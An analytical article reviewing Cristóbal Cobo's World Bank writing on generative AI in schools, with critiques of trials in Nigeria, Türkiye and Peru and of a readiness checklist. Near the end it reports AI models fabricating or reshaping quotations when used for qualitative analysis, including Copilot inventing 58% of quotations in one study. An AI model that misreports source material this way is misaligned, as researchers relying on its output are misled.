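# Cristóbal Cobo's World Bank writing on generative AI in education systems

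## Cobo's role at the World Bank and his arguments of 2023 and 2024

Cristóbal Cobo is a Chilean researcher on education technology and a senior education specialist at the World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments. Since 2023 he has written, mostly with colleagues, about what generative AI does for schools and universities and how education ministries should respond. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Schools had already used other kinds of AI, for instance to select exercises or predict which pupils would drop out.

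From 2014 to 2019, Cobo was founding director of the research centre at the Ceibal Foundation in Uruguay, according to his World Bank biography, *Cristóbal Cobo*. The centre studied Plan Ceibal, a national programme that began in 2007, gave all students in public education a free computer and connected every public school to the internet. Earlier, he spent five years as an associate researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and before that he taught at the Latin American Social Sciences Institute in Mexico. He joined the Bank in 2019. An OECD speaker profile, *Cristobal Cobo*, lists him in the Bank's Europe and Central Asia education team, where he works on AI in education and digital skills.

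The Bank's advice reaches ministries because it comes with money, projects and training. Episodes of the World Bank's EdTech podcast (2024) describe how its education technology team runs a four-week "policy academy" for officials and has tried out an index of readiness for digital schooling in countries including Nepal, Niger and the Dominican Republic. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) reports that a Bank programme has been bringing AI tools to students, teachers and school leaders in Peru's public schools since 2025. *Dr. Cristóbal Cobo*, a profile by the Qatari education forum WISE, credits him with advising more than 20 governments.

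Most of this advice is for countries the Bank classes as low- and middle-income, and it responds to what the Bank calls learning poverty, the share of 10-year-olds who cannot read and understand a simple text. Cobo and three colleagues put the figure at 90% in Sub-Saharan Africa, 56% in Latin America before the pandemic, and under 3% in the Nordic countries. Where the share is high, a cheap tutor on a phone looks attractive even to people who distrust it.

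The main texts, with their co-authors and the best dates the evidence allows, are these:

- **By July 2023:** *How to use ChatGPT to support teachers*, by Tracy Wilichowski and Cobo. A bilingual copy from the Chinese site 英文巴士 (2023) carries the date 4 July 2023, so the original is no later.
- **2023 or 2024:** *AI-powered teacher training*, also by Wilichowski and Cobo.
- **Probably late 2023 or early 2024:** *A more humane education in the era of artificial intelligence*, by Cobo alone, first an opinion piece in the Spanish newspaper *El País*. He writes of technology that "12 months ago seemed like magic", which fits about a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
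- **After the first ChatGPT post:** *Separating the hype from reality*, by Wilichowski and Cobo, who refer to developments since their previous post.
- **By July 2024:** *AI revolution in education* (2024), a brief on Latin America by Ezequiel Molina, Cobo, J. Pineda and Helena Rovner. Media and Learning (2024), a European association, announced it on 26 July.
- **Probably mid-2024 or later:** *Educating for the present and the future*, by Jaime Saavedra, Cobo, Rovner and Alex Twinomugisha, who call the Latin American brief recent.
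- **2024:** *100 Student Voices on AI and Education*, which RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists under Cobo, A. Munoz-Najar and others.

The rest of the Bank work consists of readiness studies of Romania, Bulgaria and Türkiye. Outside the Bank, Molina and Cobo wrote an article on teacher policy for Funcas' *La inteligencia artificial en el sistema educativo* (2025), an issue of a Spanish economics journal.

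Bank staff sign such texts themselves, and the texts do not state the Bank's official view. That view appears in the *World Development Report 2026*, the Bank's flagship publication, which urges developing countries to adopt AI "with care but without delay". The World Bank's press release, *La IA ofrece ayuda vital a las economías en desarrollo* (2026), goes further and suggests that countries that act now could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Cobo's own posts are noticeably less enthusiastic.

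### Six uses and five ground rules

Wilichowski and Cobo wrote the first post when some school systems were trying to ban ChatGPT and some enthusiasts were calling it a cure for everything. They propose six ways a teacher could use ChatGPT and name a risk or limit for four of them.

| Use | What the teacher would do | Risk or limit that Wilichowski and Cobo name |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | Turn a dense curriculum into lesson plans and assignments | It helps with preparation, not delivery; the teacher still has to teach well |
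| Test questions | Draft multiple-choice items, essay prompts and practical tasks | None |
| Language | Improve their own command of the language they must teach in | None for the chatbot, though they think teaching in the native language would be ideal |
| Homework support | Find ideas for assignments that stir curiosity | Students have the chatbot do the homework |
| Grading | Mark one-answer tests and sort students by level | Inaccurate marks, and false accusations of cheating |
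| Tutoring | Offer students an assistant that adapts to each of them | Invented facts and disturbing conversations, if nobody supervises |

The uses Wilichowski and Cobo describe are mostly conjecture about what a chatbot could do. Their only sources on tutoring and language lessons are claims by Khan Academy and Duolingo about their own products. This was hard to avoid in the first half of 2023, and they do call for better evidence. Later evidence has best supported lesson planning. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* cites a 31% cut in planning time among secondary science teachers in England. This benefits teachers, but it does not show whether students learn more from the resulting lessons.

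The five ground rules for policymakers are more careful than the list of uses. The first is to find out how teachers and students already use ChatGPT before making any policy, and to give teachers a part in the decision. The second is to make sure every user has some "algorithmic awareness", meaning a grasp of misinformation and the ethical problems these systems raise. The third is to tell users about the tool's limitations, including bias, the countries and languages that the training data underrepresent, and the lack of evidence that it helps anyone learn. The fourth is to hold the companies accountable. Finally, and "arguably most importantly", teachers should supervise whenever children use it.

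In *AI-powered teacher training*, Wilichowski and Cobo return to the first of these problems, this time asking who prepares the teachers. They want extensive testing before any rollout and warn that AI could automate bad teaching, since it cannot tell bad practice from good. The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) has since taken much the same position, that the technology magnifies both good and bad pedagogy. The post's weakest point is its use of a 14% rise in worker productivity in other sectors, with large effects for novices, to suggest that schools could see similar benefits. At the time this was a guess. A later result cited by the OECD points the same way, at least for tutors. Student pass rates rose by 9 percentage points when inexperienced tutors had AI support, with smaller gains for experienced ones.

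### Questions before action

*A more humane education* differs from the other pieces because Cobo spends much of it on questions he does not answer. He asks what follows from letting machines think for people everywhere, what automating cognition does to the development of a new generation, and whether schools can stop teaching knowledge and skills that machines automate easily. He also asks what becomes of privacy when machines retain everything they learn, and whether anyone can justify backing generative AI when it consumes minerals and carbon and its environmental effect is still poorly known. Cobo hardly raises this last question in his posts with Wilichowski.

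He then names four areas for action. The first is infrastructure, where he suggests starting with places that have no internet access. The second is governance. He argues that governments must provide guidance, support and safeguards as well as publish a framework document, and that they may have to reinvent institutions built for other conditions. The third is protection from risks such as misinformation, manipulation, plagiarism and loss of privacy, through regulation, research and new kinds of jobs. The fourth is building people's capabilities, which includes working out what being literate now means.

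The four areas do not fully address the questions. If automating cognition might harm children's development, distributing connectivity better would spread that harm along with the benefits. Cobo responds by recommending both "openness and caution", and argues that embracing the technology without constraints can do as much damage as prohibiting it. This is sensible, but a minister approving a budget would need to know which questions must be answered first.

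### The advice that recurs

*Separating the hype from reality* comes closer to setting out a programme. In it, Wilichowski and Cobo make five recommendations, four of which recur in nearly everything Cobo has published on the subject.

The first of the four is to train teachers through coaching and continuing support rather than a single course, and to give them time and incentives to experiment. The second is AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail, and when to use them. Wilichowski and Cobo want principals and officials to have it, as well as teachers and students. The third is to set guidelines on privacy, bias and equity, and to keep revising them as the technology changes. The fourth concerns the digital divide between those who have devices, connections and the skills to use them and those who do not. Here Wilichowski and Cobo ask for cheap, simple tools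 that work where connections are poor, while elsewhere Cobo and his colleagues call for extending connectivity.

In their remaining recommendation, the most interesting one, Wilichowski and Cobo call for tools that strengthen human cognition and oppose using AI as an "answer engine". The best-known evidence for this distinction is a field experiment in Türkiye, summarised by the OECD. While they had GPT-4, students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better and those who used a version built for tutoring did 127% better, but after losing access students did 17% worse. The OECD concludes that generative AI can undermine learning unless its designers build it to help students acquire skills. The recommendation was therefore a good one, and it implies that a ministry cannot judge a tool by how well students do while using it.

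Wilichowski and Cobo also advise policymakers to start small, but warn that small tests reveal little about how effects differ between groups of students. Suppose a ministry gives an AI tutor to 200 students chosen at random and compares them with 200 others. Under the usual statistical conventions, the pilot can reliably detect an average gain of about 0.28 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely test scores are spread). If a tenth of the students have a disability, there are only 20 of them in each group, and the tutor would have to raise their scores by almost 0.9 standard deviations for the pilot to detect the gain reliably. Few school programmes of any kind achieve that. If the ministry tests whole schools or classes, as ministries normally must, the gains have to be larger still to be detected. A pilot can therefore look like a success while the tool does nothing for the students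 who most need help, or harms them.

The pair next recommend partners from outside the state because projects with such support tend to get better results. But a good result from a pilot with a capable charity may overstate what the ministry will get when it runs the programme alone, a complication they do not discuss.

### Bans and prevalence

The first ChatGPT post includes a three-sentence case against bans. A ban is unlikely to be productive because the technology is becoming more prevalent, just as it would be impractical to keep students off the internet, which is part of daily life. Policymakers should therefore concentrate on using ChatGPT as effectively as possible.

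The widespread use of chatbots bears on whether a ban can work, because a school cannot stop a student from using one at home. It is a much weaker argument for using chatbots in schools, since that conclusion doesn't follow without evidence that they help students learn. Wilichowski and Cobo themselves tell policymakers to stress how little evidence there is that chatbots are useful for learning.

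Even the first inference is weaker than it appears. Phones are at least as common as chatbots, and many school systems now restrict them for the whole school day. Such a rule can change what happens in a classroom even if phones remain common elsewhere.

Generative AI is also not used everywhere. According to the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, 37% use it for work. A study of AI and education in the global South by Mexicanos Primero, a Mexican education group, cites UNESCO's 2023 finding that classrooms outside the most technologically advanced countries do not use computers on a large scale. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023) describes how researchers gave teachers in Sierra Leone a chatbot. Some came to use it often, but infrastructure remained a barrier for many. Saavedra, Cobo and colleagues describe the same divide within countries, where students at elite high schools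 use ChatGPT while other schools have no internet. Schools without internet have no ChatGPT use to ban, and adopting it would mean spending money that could go to something else.

The remaining argument is narrower but decent. Where students already use chatbots on their own, a school that bans chatbots loses the chance to teach students when the answers are wrong and when to think without help. This supports teaching AI literacy but not buying an AI tutor.

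The sharpest contrary judgement comes from Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* (2026), the product of a yearlong study by the American think tank's Center for Universal Education. Brookings finds that on the current trajectory the potential risks to students overshadow the benefits. In its Spanish summary, *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), Brookings explains that it did not want to wait a decade to conduct a post-mortem. It worries, much as Cobo did in *El País*, that students may hand over their thinking, and with it the attention, memory and self-control that later learning depends on.

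Cobo's texts contain a partial answer to this. Brookings does not call for a general ban either, and several of its twelve recommendations are in line with his posts: AI literacy for everyone, prepared teachers, and tools that "teach, not tell". Its verdict also depends on the present course continuing, a course Cobo never endorsed, and is a judgement about potential harm, not a measurement of gains against losses. Brookings favours limits on phones during the school day but would let teachers make exceptions for lessons, since a phone may be the only technology the poorest schools have.

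Brookings and Cobo still disagree about what to do while the conditions are unmet. Brookings asks teachers to identify work that should stay "AI-resistant", such as discussion among students and finding one's own voice in writing. The closest advice in Cobo's 2023 post is to set questions that ChatGPT cannot answer, and there are fewer of those with every new model. His posts give a good account of what a ministry lacks when its teachers have had no training, but they do not advise it to wait, which is sometimes the right course if Brookings is right about the current direction.

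Cobo has since moved some way in that direction. In *Cartografías en borrador*, a piece for a Colombian teachers' magazine, Cobo (2025) compared what is known about AI and teaching to a draft map with dragons still marked on the oceans. In October 2026 he told the Galician newspaper *La Voz de Galicia* that one could begin by talking to children about AI without letting them use it. He does not favour strict age limits, as Pérez Vilar (2026) reports in *Con los niños se podría empezar por hablarles de la inteligencia artificial*. Still, his suggestion would restrict use for the youngest children, and the prevalence of chatbots is not an argument against it.

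### Replacing teachers

Wilichowski and Cobo open their first ChatGPT post with the worldwide shortage of 69 million teachers and ask whether a chatbot might fill the gap. They answer that it should support teachers, and predict that more than one policymaker will be tempted to go further. In the post on training they give a reason: teaching depends on human relationships, and experience during and since the pandemic suggests that a trainer or coach must be present in person to change what people do.

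Saavedra, Cobo, Rovner and Twinomugisha allow an exception for poor countries with a serious shortage of teachers. There, they write, an AI tutor could provide instruction with a human tutor's guidance, which may be better than no teacher or "one with few skills". They add that it should only be "a temporary fix", because technology cannot replace trained teachers.

The rule and the exception do not strictly contradict each other, because the rule compares AI with a trained teacher and the exception compares it with no teacher at all. *Promover y proteger la acción de los docentes*, a policy note from the Teacher Task Force, an international alliance on teachers, insists that teachers are irreplaceable, but that principle offers little help to a child who doesn't have one.

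The exception could be applied too widely. "No teacher" is easy to verify, but "few skills" is a matter of degree, and in the post on training Wilichowski and Cobo describe many education systems whose teachers lack the subject knowledge and teaching skills to improve learning. Read together, the two posts could extend the exception to a large share of the classrooms where learning poverty is worst. In these classrooms, AI could instead support the weak teacher, who would remain in charge, and the OECD's result on inexperienced tutors gives some reason to try this first.

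The case for the tutor also depends heavily on the arrangement being "temporary", but the four colleagues set no date or condition for ending it, and they say that giving everyone a decent education could take decades. A finance ministry that has found a cheap substitute has less reason to pay for training and salaries, so the arrangement could easily prolong the teacher shortage that justified it. It would be safer to tie the tutor to a funded plan for recruiting teachers.

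The evidence for the exception is also thin. The four colleagues cite only the XPRIZE competition in support. This may be the Global Learning XPRIZE, which ended in 2019 and tested tablet software for basic reading, writing and arithmetic in Tanzanian villages. That competition is relevant to children without schools, but its software was not a chatbot and could not invent facts in conversation with a child. Wilichowski and Cobo had identified that danger in 2023 and proposed having a teacher in the room to address it.

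## Trials and case studies in the 2024 brief on Latin America

The 2023 posts cite hardly any studies of schools. Molina and colleagues wrote *AI revolution in education*, the brief on Latin America and the Caribbean, between March and June 2024. It collects trials and cases for nine uses of AI: four for teachers, two for students and three for administrators.

| Use | Main example | What supports it |
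|---|---|---|
| Mentoring recruits and new teachers | "Quiero Ser Profe", Chile | An evaluation of scripted chatbots without AI |
| Feedback on teaching | TeachFX, United States | A randomized trial of software that analyses classroom speech |
| Lesson plans | UmmIA, Chile | Studies of structured lesson plans, not of AI |
| Routine paperwork | Grading and record-keeping software | Five papers, four of them favourable |
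| Tutoring | ALEKS, Ecuador | A randomized trial of adaptive software |
| Student assignments | ChatGPT | Surveys of teachers |
| Administrative assistants | Uplanner and DRUID | Reports from vendors and their clients |
| Dropout warnings | Systems in Chile, Peru and Uruguay | Studies of prediction |
| Placing teachers and pupils | Ecuador, Chile and Peru | Studies of matching algorithms |

Molina and colleagues acknowledge early on "a lack of rigorous evidence" on whether these innovations work, and they call for careful pilots and impact assessments. Such evidence was still scarce more than a year later, when Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools. But the caveat doesn't go far enough, because the best-designed studies in the brief mostly tested software other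 than generative AI.

### What the cited studies tested

The main evidence on student learning comes from a randomized controlled trial of over 5,000 first-year students in technical higher education in Ecuador. Students given a six-month licence for ALEKS, a remedial mathematics program, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher in mathematics and were 9 percentage points less likely to fail at least one course.

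These are good results, but ALEKS is adaptive software, an older kind of AI that picks each student's next exercise from a stock of questions. A speaker in a World Bank (2025) video about the Bank's later work in Nigeria says that none of these earlier tools really use generative AI. The students with licences also seem to have spent more hours on mathematics overall, so some of the gain may come from extra study.

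Molina and colleagues argue that AI tutors could deliver benefits similar to those of human tutors, cheaply and to many more students. They cite a meta-analysis in which human tutoring programmes raised learning by 0.37 standard deviations on average. The same meta-analysis found larger effects when the tutors were teachers or trained assistants than when they were parents or volunteers. If the effect depends on who does the tutoring, the average for human tutors is a poor basis for predicting the effect of AI tutors.

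TeachFX records a lesson and reports to the teacher on who spoke and how. In a trial with 523 mathematics and science teachers in Utah, a randomly chosen group received weekly emails about their "focusing questions", which press students to explain their reasoning. After five weeks, these teachers asked 20% more focusing questions than the control group. This is decent evidence that automated feedback can change a teacher's habit, but the result that Molina and colleagues report doesn't cover whether the students learned more.

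The brief's summary and body contradict each other on Chile's "Quiero Ser Profe", a programme that encourages school-leavers to become teachers. In the summary, Molina and colleagues credit the programme's "AI-enhanced chatbots" with significant effects on enrolment in teacher training. In the body, they explain that the evaluated programme used human tutors and pre-programmed chatbots without AI, and that the tutors did better. A second evaluation, with generative AI added, was still under way in 2024, so there was not yet a finding to support the summary's claim about AI.

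Ecuador's system for placing teachers is the brief's loosest use of the term "AI". It uses deferred acceptance, a fixed procedure that is decades older than ChatGPT and needs no AI. Each candidate applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected candidates then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until none of them has a school left to try. Warning candidates who were likely to end up without a post, and suggesting other schools, led more of them to change their applications and secure a post, which is a useful result for a ministry with vacancies to fill.

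The evidence for AI administrative assistants is mostly marketing. DRUID, a chatbot company, reports a 60% cut in the time needed to serve students and a 30% rise in satisfaction. It also lists as a benefit a forecast that AI-enabled software will support 55% of university programmes. Molina and colleagues say independent evaluations of DRUID and Uplanner would be valuable, but they repeat the companies' claims at length.

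### AI tutors in Nigeria and Türkiye

Better evidence on generative AI soon followed, some of it from the Bank. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State, and they thank Cobo for his support with it. First-year senior secondary students volunteered, and a lottery assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group. Over six weeks in June and July 2024, the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions in which pairs of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the opening prompt, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just give answers, and then walked around the room keeping students on task.

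Students who had won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not, on a pencil-and-paper test at the end of the programme. The better-known figure of 0.31 also includes questions about AI and digital skills, which the programme was bound to improve. The gain was 0.21 on the school's regular English exam, which covered much more than the sessions did. Students who already did well and those from better-off homes gained more.

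The trial has some serious weaknesses. Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test, so the students who took it may not have been comparable across the two groups, even though a lottery had assigned them. When De Simone and colleagues reweight the results to allow for this, the gain falls to 0.19 in English and 0.13 on the regular exam. Leaving out the largest school cuts the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16. They attribute this drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly widens the margin of error rather than lowering the estimate. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, later reproduced every table and figure in the paper, which rules out calculation errors but does not address these problems.

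De Simone and colleagues also translate the gain into 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The conversion implies that a normal year in a Nigerian school adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the figure reflects slow learning in the schools as much as the chatbot's effect. They predict gains of about 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year with perfect attendance, assuming that every extra session helps as much as the last. That would exceed the two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported for one-to-one human tutoring in 1984. The last sessions took place on 11 July and the final test on 11 and 12 July, so the trial cannot show whether the six-week gain lasted.

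The most important point for a ministry is that the control group received no extra lessons. Each student in the programme group had about 13 hours of extra English, with a teacher present, a classmate to talk to and lesson guides that followed the curriculum. Three members of the team say in *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, a World Bank blog post, that they cannot isolate the chatbot's effect. They believe it played a central part because after-school tutoring without AI usually achieves less, and they may be right. The paper suggests adding a group taught by human tutors without technology, which would be a much better test.

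The field experiment with GPT-4 in Türkiye used a stricter comparison. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned about fifty high-school classes, with nearly 1,000 students, to three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions, and reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2025. In every session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then sat an exam without any help. The groups differed only in what they used to practise. One had an ordinary chatbot, another had a tutor version with the correct solutions and teachers' advice in its instructions, and the control group had textbooks and notes.

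Students in the control group averaged 32% on the exam. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored about 5 percentage points lower, the 17% drop that the OECD quotes. Those who had practised with the tutor version did more than twice as well as the control group during practice, but scored almost exactly the same on the exam.

The Nigerian and Turkish results can be reconciled because the two teams made different comparisons. The Nigerian team compared a chatbot session with no session, while the Turkish team compared practice with a chatbot to practice without one. The results would both follow if a well-designed AI tutor were about as good as a supervised hour with a textbook. Such a tutor would still be valuable where nobody can supervise students or where they have no usable textbook, but this is a much smaller claim than the one about years of schooling.

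In the Türkiye trial, the ordinary chatbot answered practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but Bastani and colleagues trace the harm mainly to students asking for solutions instead of working them out, and a more accurate chatbot could make that more tempting. Students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Satisfaction surveys are therefore very weak evidence of learning. Molina and colleagues rely on one for a Chilean mentoring programme for new teachers, reporting a score of 4.1 out of 5.

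Results since then are mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), university students allowed to use any chatbot learned more than those forbidden to, and the gain shrank but persisted after they lost access. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one study in which a little AI mathematics practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils, and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades. Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 causal papers in its November 2026 update, up from 20 in March, and still warns against generalising from them across American schools.

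### Riley's objection

Molina and colleagues deserve credit for including a critic. Benjamin Riley, founder of the consultancy Cognitive Resonance, argues that enthusiasts misjudge what technology can do in education because they misunderstand how people think and learn. He and the writer Daisy Christodoulou also found that AI tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo sometimes made basic math errors and gave students wrong feedback. Molina and colleagues respond that developers should build tutors in close collaboration with education experts and cognitive scientists.

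This answer addresses the errors well but the broader complaint less well. The Turkish tutor version had teachers' solutions in its instructions and did no harm, and the Nigerian prompts drew on research on learning, such as the value of having students retrieve facts from memory. But if students learn by making an effort they would rather avoid, a tool that can always supply the answer hinders their learning unless it is restricted. Expert advice improves the restrictions, but students are still tempted to ask for the answer. The Turkish tutor group's flat exam scores suggest that Riley has a point, though four sessions are too few to prove it.

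### Teachers' time and the Peru programme

According to the brief, AI will reduce teachers' paperwork. Molina and colleagues count four of five papers as favourable, but one of the works they cite dates from 2005 and is about computers in general. Molina later took part in a direct test in Peru, where teachers used Microsoft's Copilot. He told Microsoft that the team had expected AI to help teachers "design better and faster lessons and use the extra time" for their students.

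*Not Faster, but Better* (Glave, Lopez and colleagues, including Molina, 2026) covered all 390 public schools in metropolitan Lima that teach sixth grade. Teachers in 196 of them could attend a one-day training and received a Copilot licence and weekly WhatsApp messages for eight months. Use of AI rose sharply among the 1,269 teachers in the study, but the programme saved no time on any core task. The trained teachers wrote clearly better prompts and were better at spotting weak AI output, and older teachers, who started furthest behind, improved most. The World Bank's own account of the programme reports the better prompts but not the lack of time savings.

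The Peruvian finding conflicts with the 31% cut in planning time among science teachers in England. That saving may not carry over to a light programme for primary teachers in Lima, so a ministry should not count on saved hours when working out whether licences pay for themselves. The Peruvian result supports the recurring advice to train teachers, since even a single day of training with follow-up improved their judgement of chatbot output.

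AI lesson planning is also supposed to improve the quality of lessons. Molina and colleagues describe it as an enhanced version of structured lesson plans, which have raised learning by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. They also cite evidence that teachers who depart from such plans often make the lessons worse. It is not known whether changes written by AI would be any better. FutureEd, an American think tank, describes an experiment with 193 teachers in a Turkish private school chain, reported in a 2026 draft, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Alp Sungu, who also worked on the experiment with students, thinks teachers may be using AI to replace their own work, with very little interaction, and ending up with inadequate materials.

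In Peru, an AI mathematics tutor and career coach have reached about 4,500 final-year secondary students in 85 Lima schools since March 2026. The Bank says the "central open question" is whether the early gains will lead to more learning. The trial meant to find out, *The Personalization Trap* (2026), is registered to end on 15 December 2026. The question in its subtitle, whether AI tutoring builds learners or dependence, is close to Riley's.

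### Cheating and redesigned assignments

In a survey that Molina and colleagues cite, 59% of American teachers believed that their students used generative AI for school, and 68% had used a detection tool. Molina and colleagues warn that these tools can lead to false accusations against honest students and damage relations between teachers and classes. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest essays would flag 10,000 a year if 100,000 honest students each handed in ten.

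Molina and colleagues would rather have teachers change their assignments, setting tasks AI can't do because they need higher-order skills such as critical analysis and original insight. The 2023 ChatGPT post gave similar advice, but it quickly became outdated. Current models write competent analysis and argument. They can also break down, test and debug programming problems, which was the brief's example of what computer science teaching should focus on. Personal reflections and multimedia, which Molina and colleagues thought were harder for AI to replicate, are now easy to generate too. These tasks are still worth setting because students need the practice, but teachers can no longer treat unsupervised work of this kind as proof of who did the thinking.

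Their suggestion of more writing in class has held up much better because it doesn't depend on AI's limitations. Students who write under supervision without a device cannot consult a chatbot, however good it is. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study of university courses, makes the same distinction between closed-book exams and work done at home, and recommends that anyone designing unsupervised assessments assume students will use AI.

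Molina and colleagues also compare chatbots to calculators, which teachers allow for some mathematics assignments and not for others. They would permit AI for teaching higher-order skills and restrict it for teaching basic knowledge. The restriction is sound, but the argument for permitting AI assumes that the student still does the hard part, which with a calculator is deciding what to calculate. A chatbot can do that part too, so a teacher who permits it has to decide what the student will do alone and check that separately.

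### Partnerships

The brief recommends partnerships with companies, universities and charities, through joint research, shared data, easier procurement, teacher training and prize competitions. It adds conditions that many such lists omit, including performance benchmarks tied to student outcomes and rules on data rights and conflicts of interest. The benchmarks matter most, since DRUID's figures show what happens when a vendor chooses its own measures.

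A trial of Copilot among teachers in Lima, Peru, found no evidence of time saved, even though Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped to fund it. The researchers had registered the study in advance, and the graders who scored the teachers' prompts did not know who had received the training. A ministry can ask for both safeguards in a contract. For an AI tutor, it should also ask for a comparison group that practises for the same number of hours and a final test taken without the tool.

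### Scoring a ministry with the checklist

The brief ends with a checklist of 20 items in seven areas for AI readiness, an education system's capacity to use AI well and manage its risks. A ministry could have done its paperwork well while most of its schools lack a usable internet connection.

| Area | The imagined ministry | Score | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | No adequate internet; some devices and technical support | 2 | 5 |
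| Data | Full student records and strong privacy rules; partial data exchange | 5 | 6 |
| Teachers | Limited training, sporadic follow-up, an informal network | 3 | 6 |
| Curriculum and assessment | Some AI literacy and materials; assessment unchanged | 2 | 6 |
| Institutions | An AI unit, an active advisory group and clear roles | 6 | 6 |
| Policy | A full strategy, ethical guidelines and data regulation | 6 | 6 |
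| Monitoring | A basic framework and occasional evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **26** | **39** |

The printed maximum score is 32, but the scoring rules give 39. The first item, on internet connections, is a yes/no question worth one point, and the other nineteen have three levels worth up to two points each (1 + 19 × 2 = 39). A total of 32 would be correct if eight of the twenty items were yes/no questions, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

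The error changes the imagined ministry's rating. The brief counts 24 to 32 points as high readiness, 16 to 23 as moderate and anything less as low, and gives no label for a score above 32. On this scale, the ministry's 26 points count as high readiness. The thresholds of 24 and 16 are 75% and 50% of 32. Applying the same percentages to 39 points would raise them to 30 and 20, and the ministry would rate as moderate.

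Even the corrected score is too high for this ministry. Adequate internet earns one point and an active advisory group earns two, so a ministry whose schools lack adequate internet could still score 38 out of 39. A better rule would require adequate internet for any online tool, whatever the total score, and use the seven subtotals to decide what to fix first. For this ministry, the priorities would be internet connections and teacher training, since another strategy document would not raise its score.

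## What students in ten countries said about AI

Molina and colleagues relied mainly on surveys of teachers for information about students' use of chatbots. Later the same year, *100 Student Voices on AI and Education* (Cobo, Bertrand and Munoz Najar, 2024) reported on group discussions with students in Cameroon, Colombia, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Mali, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and Rwanda. The Mastercard Foundation helped fund the work.

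With help from local Bank staff, the team picked one institution in each country, nine of them universities and one a technical institute in Peru. They held the discussions over Microsoft Teams in English, French or Spanish, and asked about access, ethics, learning, careers and how ready the institution was. The text gives the number of students as 100, but the table of institutions adds up to 111. The first nine countries in the table total 100 and Rwanda, the last, adds 11, so the figure in the text may leave Rwanda out.

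This way of recruiting affected who took part. Students needed a connection good enough for a video call, so those with the worst internet could not join and describe their connection problems. Students in Georgia and Indonesia presumably had to take part in English. All the participants had agreed to spend time talking about AI, so they probably used it more than their classmates did.

### How software handled the students' words

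Facilitators took notes under set themes. The team transcribed the recordings with Rev.ai, a speech-to-text program, and used the transcripts to fill out the notes. ChatGPT translated notes that were not in English. Claude then organised the notes and drafted a report on each country. Finally, the researchers looked for common findings in the country reports.

Cobo and colleagues disclose all this in an annex, to their credit, but they do not describe checking Claude's drafts against the recordings. Some of the quotations don't sound like speech. A Georgian student is quoted as saying that paid tools were "potentially hindering access for students with financial constraints", which seems more likely to be a summary that ended up inside quotation marks. An Ethiopian student's remark about summarising articles appears twice, with different wording. The findings omit the ten students from Mali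 without explanation.

This kind of analysis can be unreliable. In September 2024, a month before the Bank paper came out, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, had Microsoft's Copilot look for themes in five sets of health research data. On average, 58% of the quotations it supplied were fabricated, and it drew mostly on the first two or three pages. The method matters, however. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, a 2025 reply to Jowsey and colleagues, describes a step-by-step analysis in which all 21 sampled quotations were in the data.

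Newer models do better. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet on the transcript of a two-hour focus group. Neither model invented a quotation, but a tenth of the excerpts Claude selected were the researchers' words, not the participants'. The models were as good as human analysts at sorting remarks into set categories but less consistent at finding themes on their own.

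The broad findings are probably sound, because Cobo and colleagues mostly needed the model to sort material, and their facilitators had been in the discussions. The exact wording is less trustworthy. A modest check would have helped. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) had people analyse two of its five groups independently, and compared their results with the model's before using the model on the rest.

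### What the students described

Students used AI for essays, code, research, images and podcast editing. Nigerian economics students asked ChatGPT to explain theories as if to a 16-year-old. Indonesian students debugged code with it, and a Rwandan student used AI to launch a website without spending months learning how. One Nigerian called ChatGPT and the paraphrasing tool Quillbot "the easiest and fastest ways to get solutions".

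Cobo and colleagues conclude that students use AI for more than cheating. That is surely right, but students had reason not to admit to cheating in a discussion arranged through their own university. Rwandan students also mentioned Undetectable.ai, which Cobo and colleagues describe as a detector of AI text, but which also rewrites AI text so that detectors will miss it.

The main barriers were cost and internet access. Some tools required a subscription, which shut out poorer students unless their university paid, and the internet was unreliable in parts of Cameroon and Rwanda.

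Many students feared becoming dependent on AI. Nigerian students worried that they would let it produce their academic work instead of thinking critically, and Peruvian students warned against accepting its answers without looking at other sources. They have good reason to worry, because students in the field experiment in Türkiye who practised with an ordinary chatbot learned less and did not notice.

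Engineering and IT departments had often added AI to their courses while other departments lagged behind, and a Mexican student asked that all lecturers get the same training. Cobo and colleagues also report that younger lecturers are more open to AI than older ones, but they base this on students' impressions because they interviewed no lecturers.

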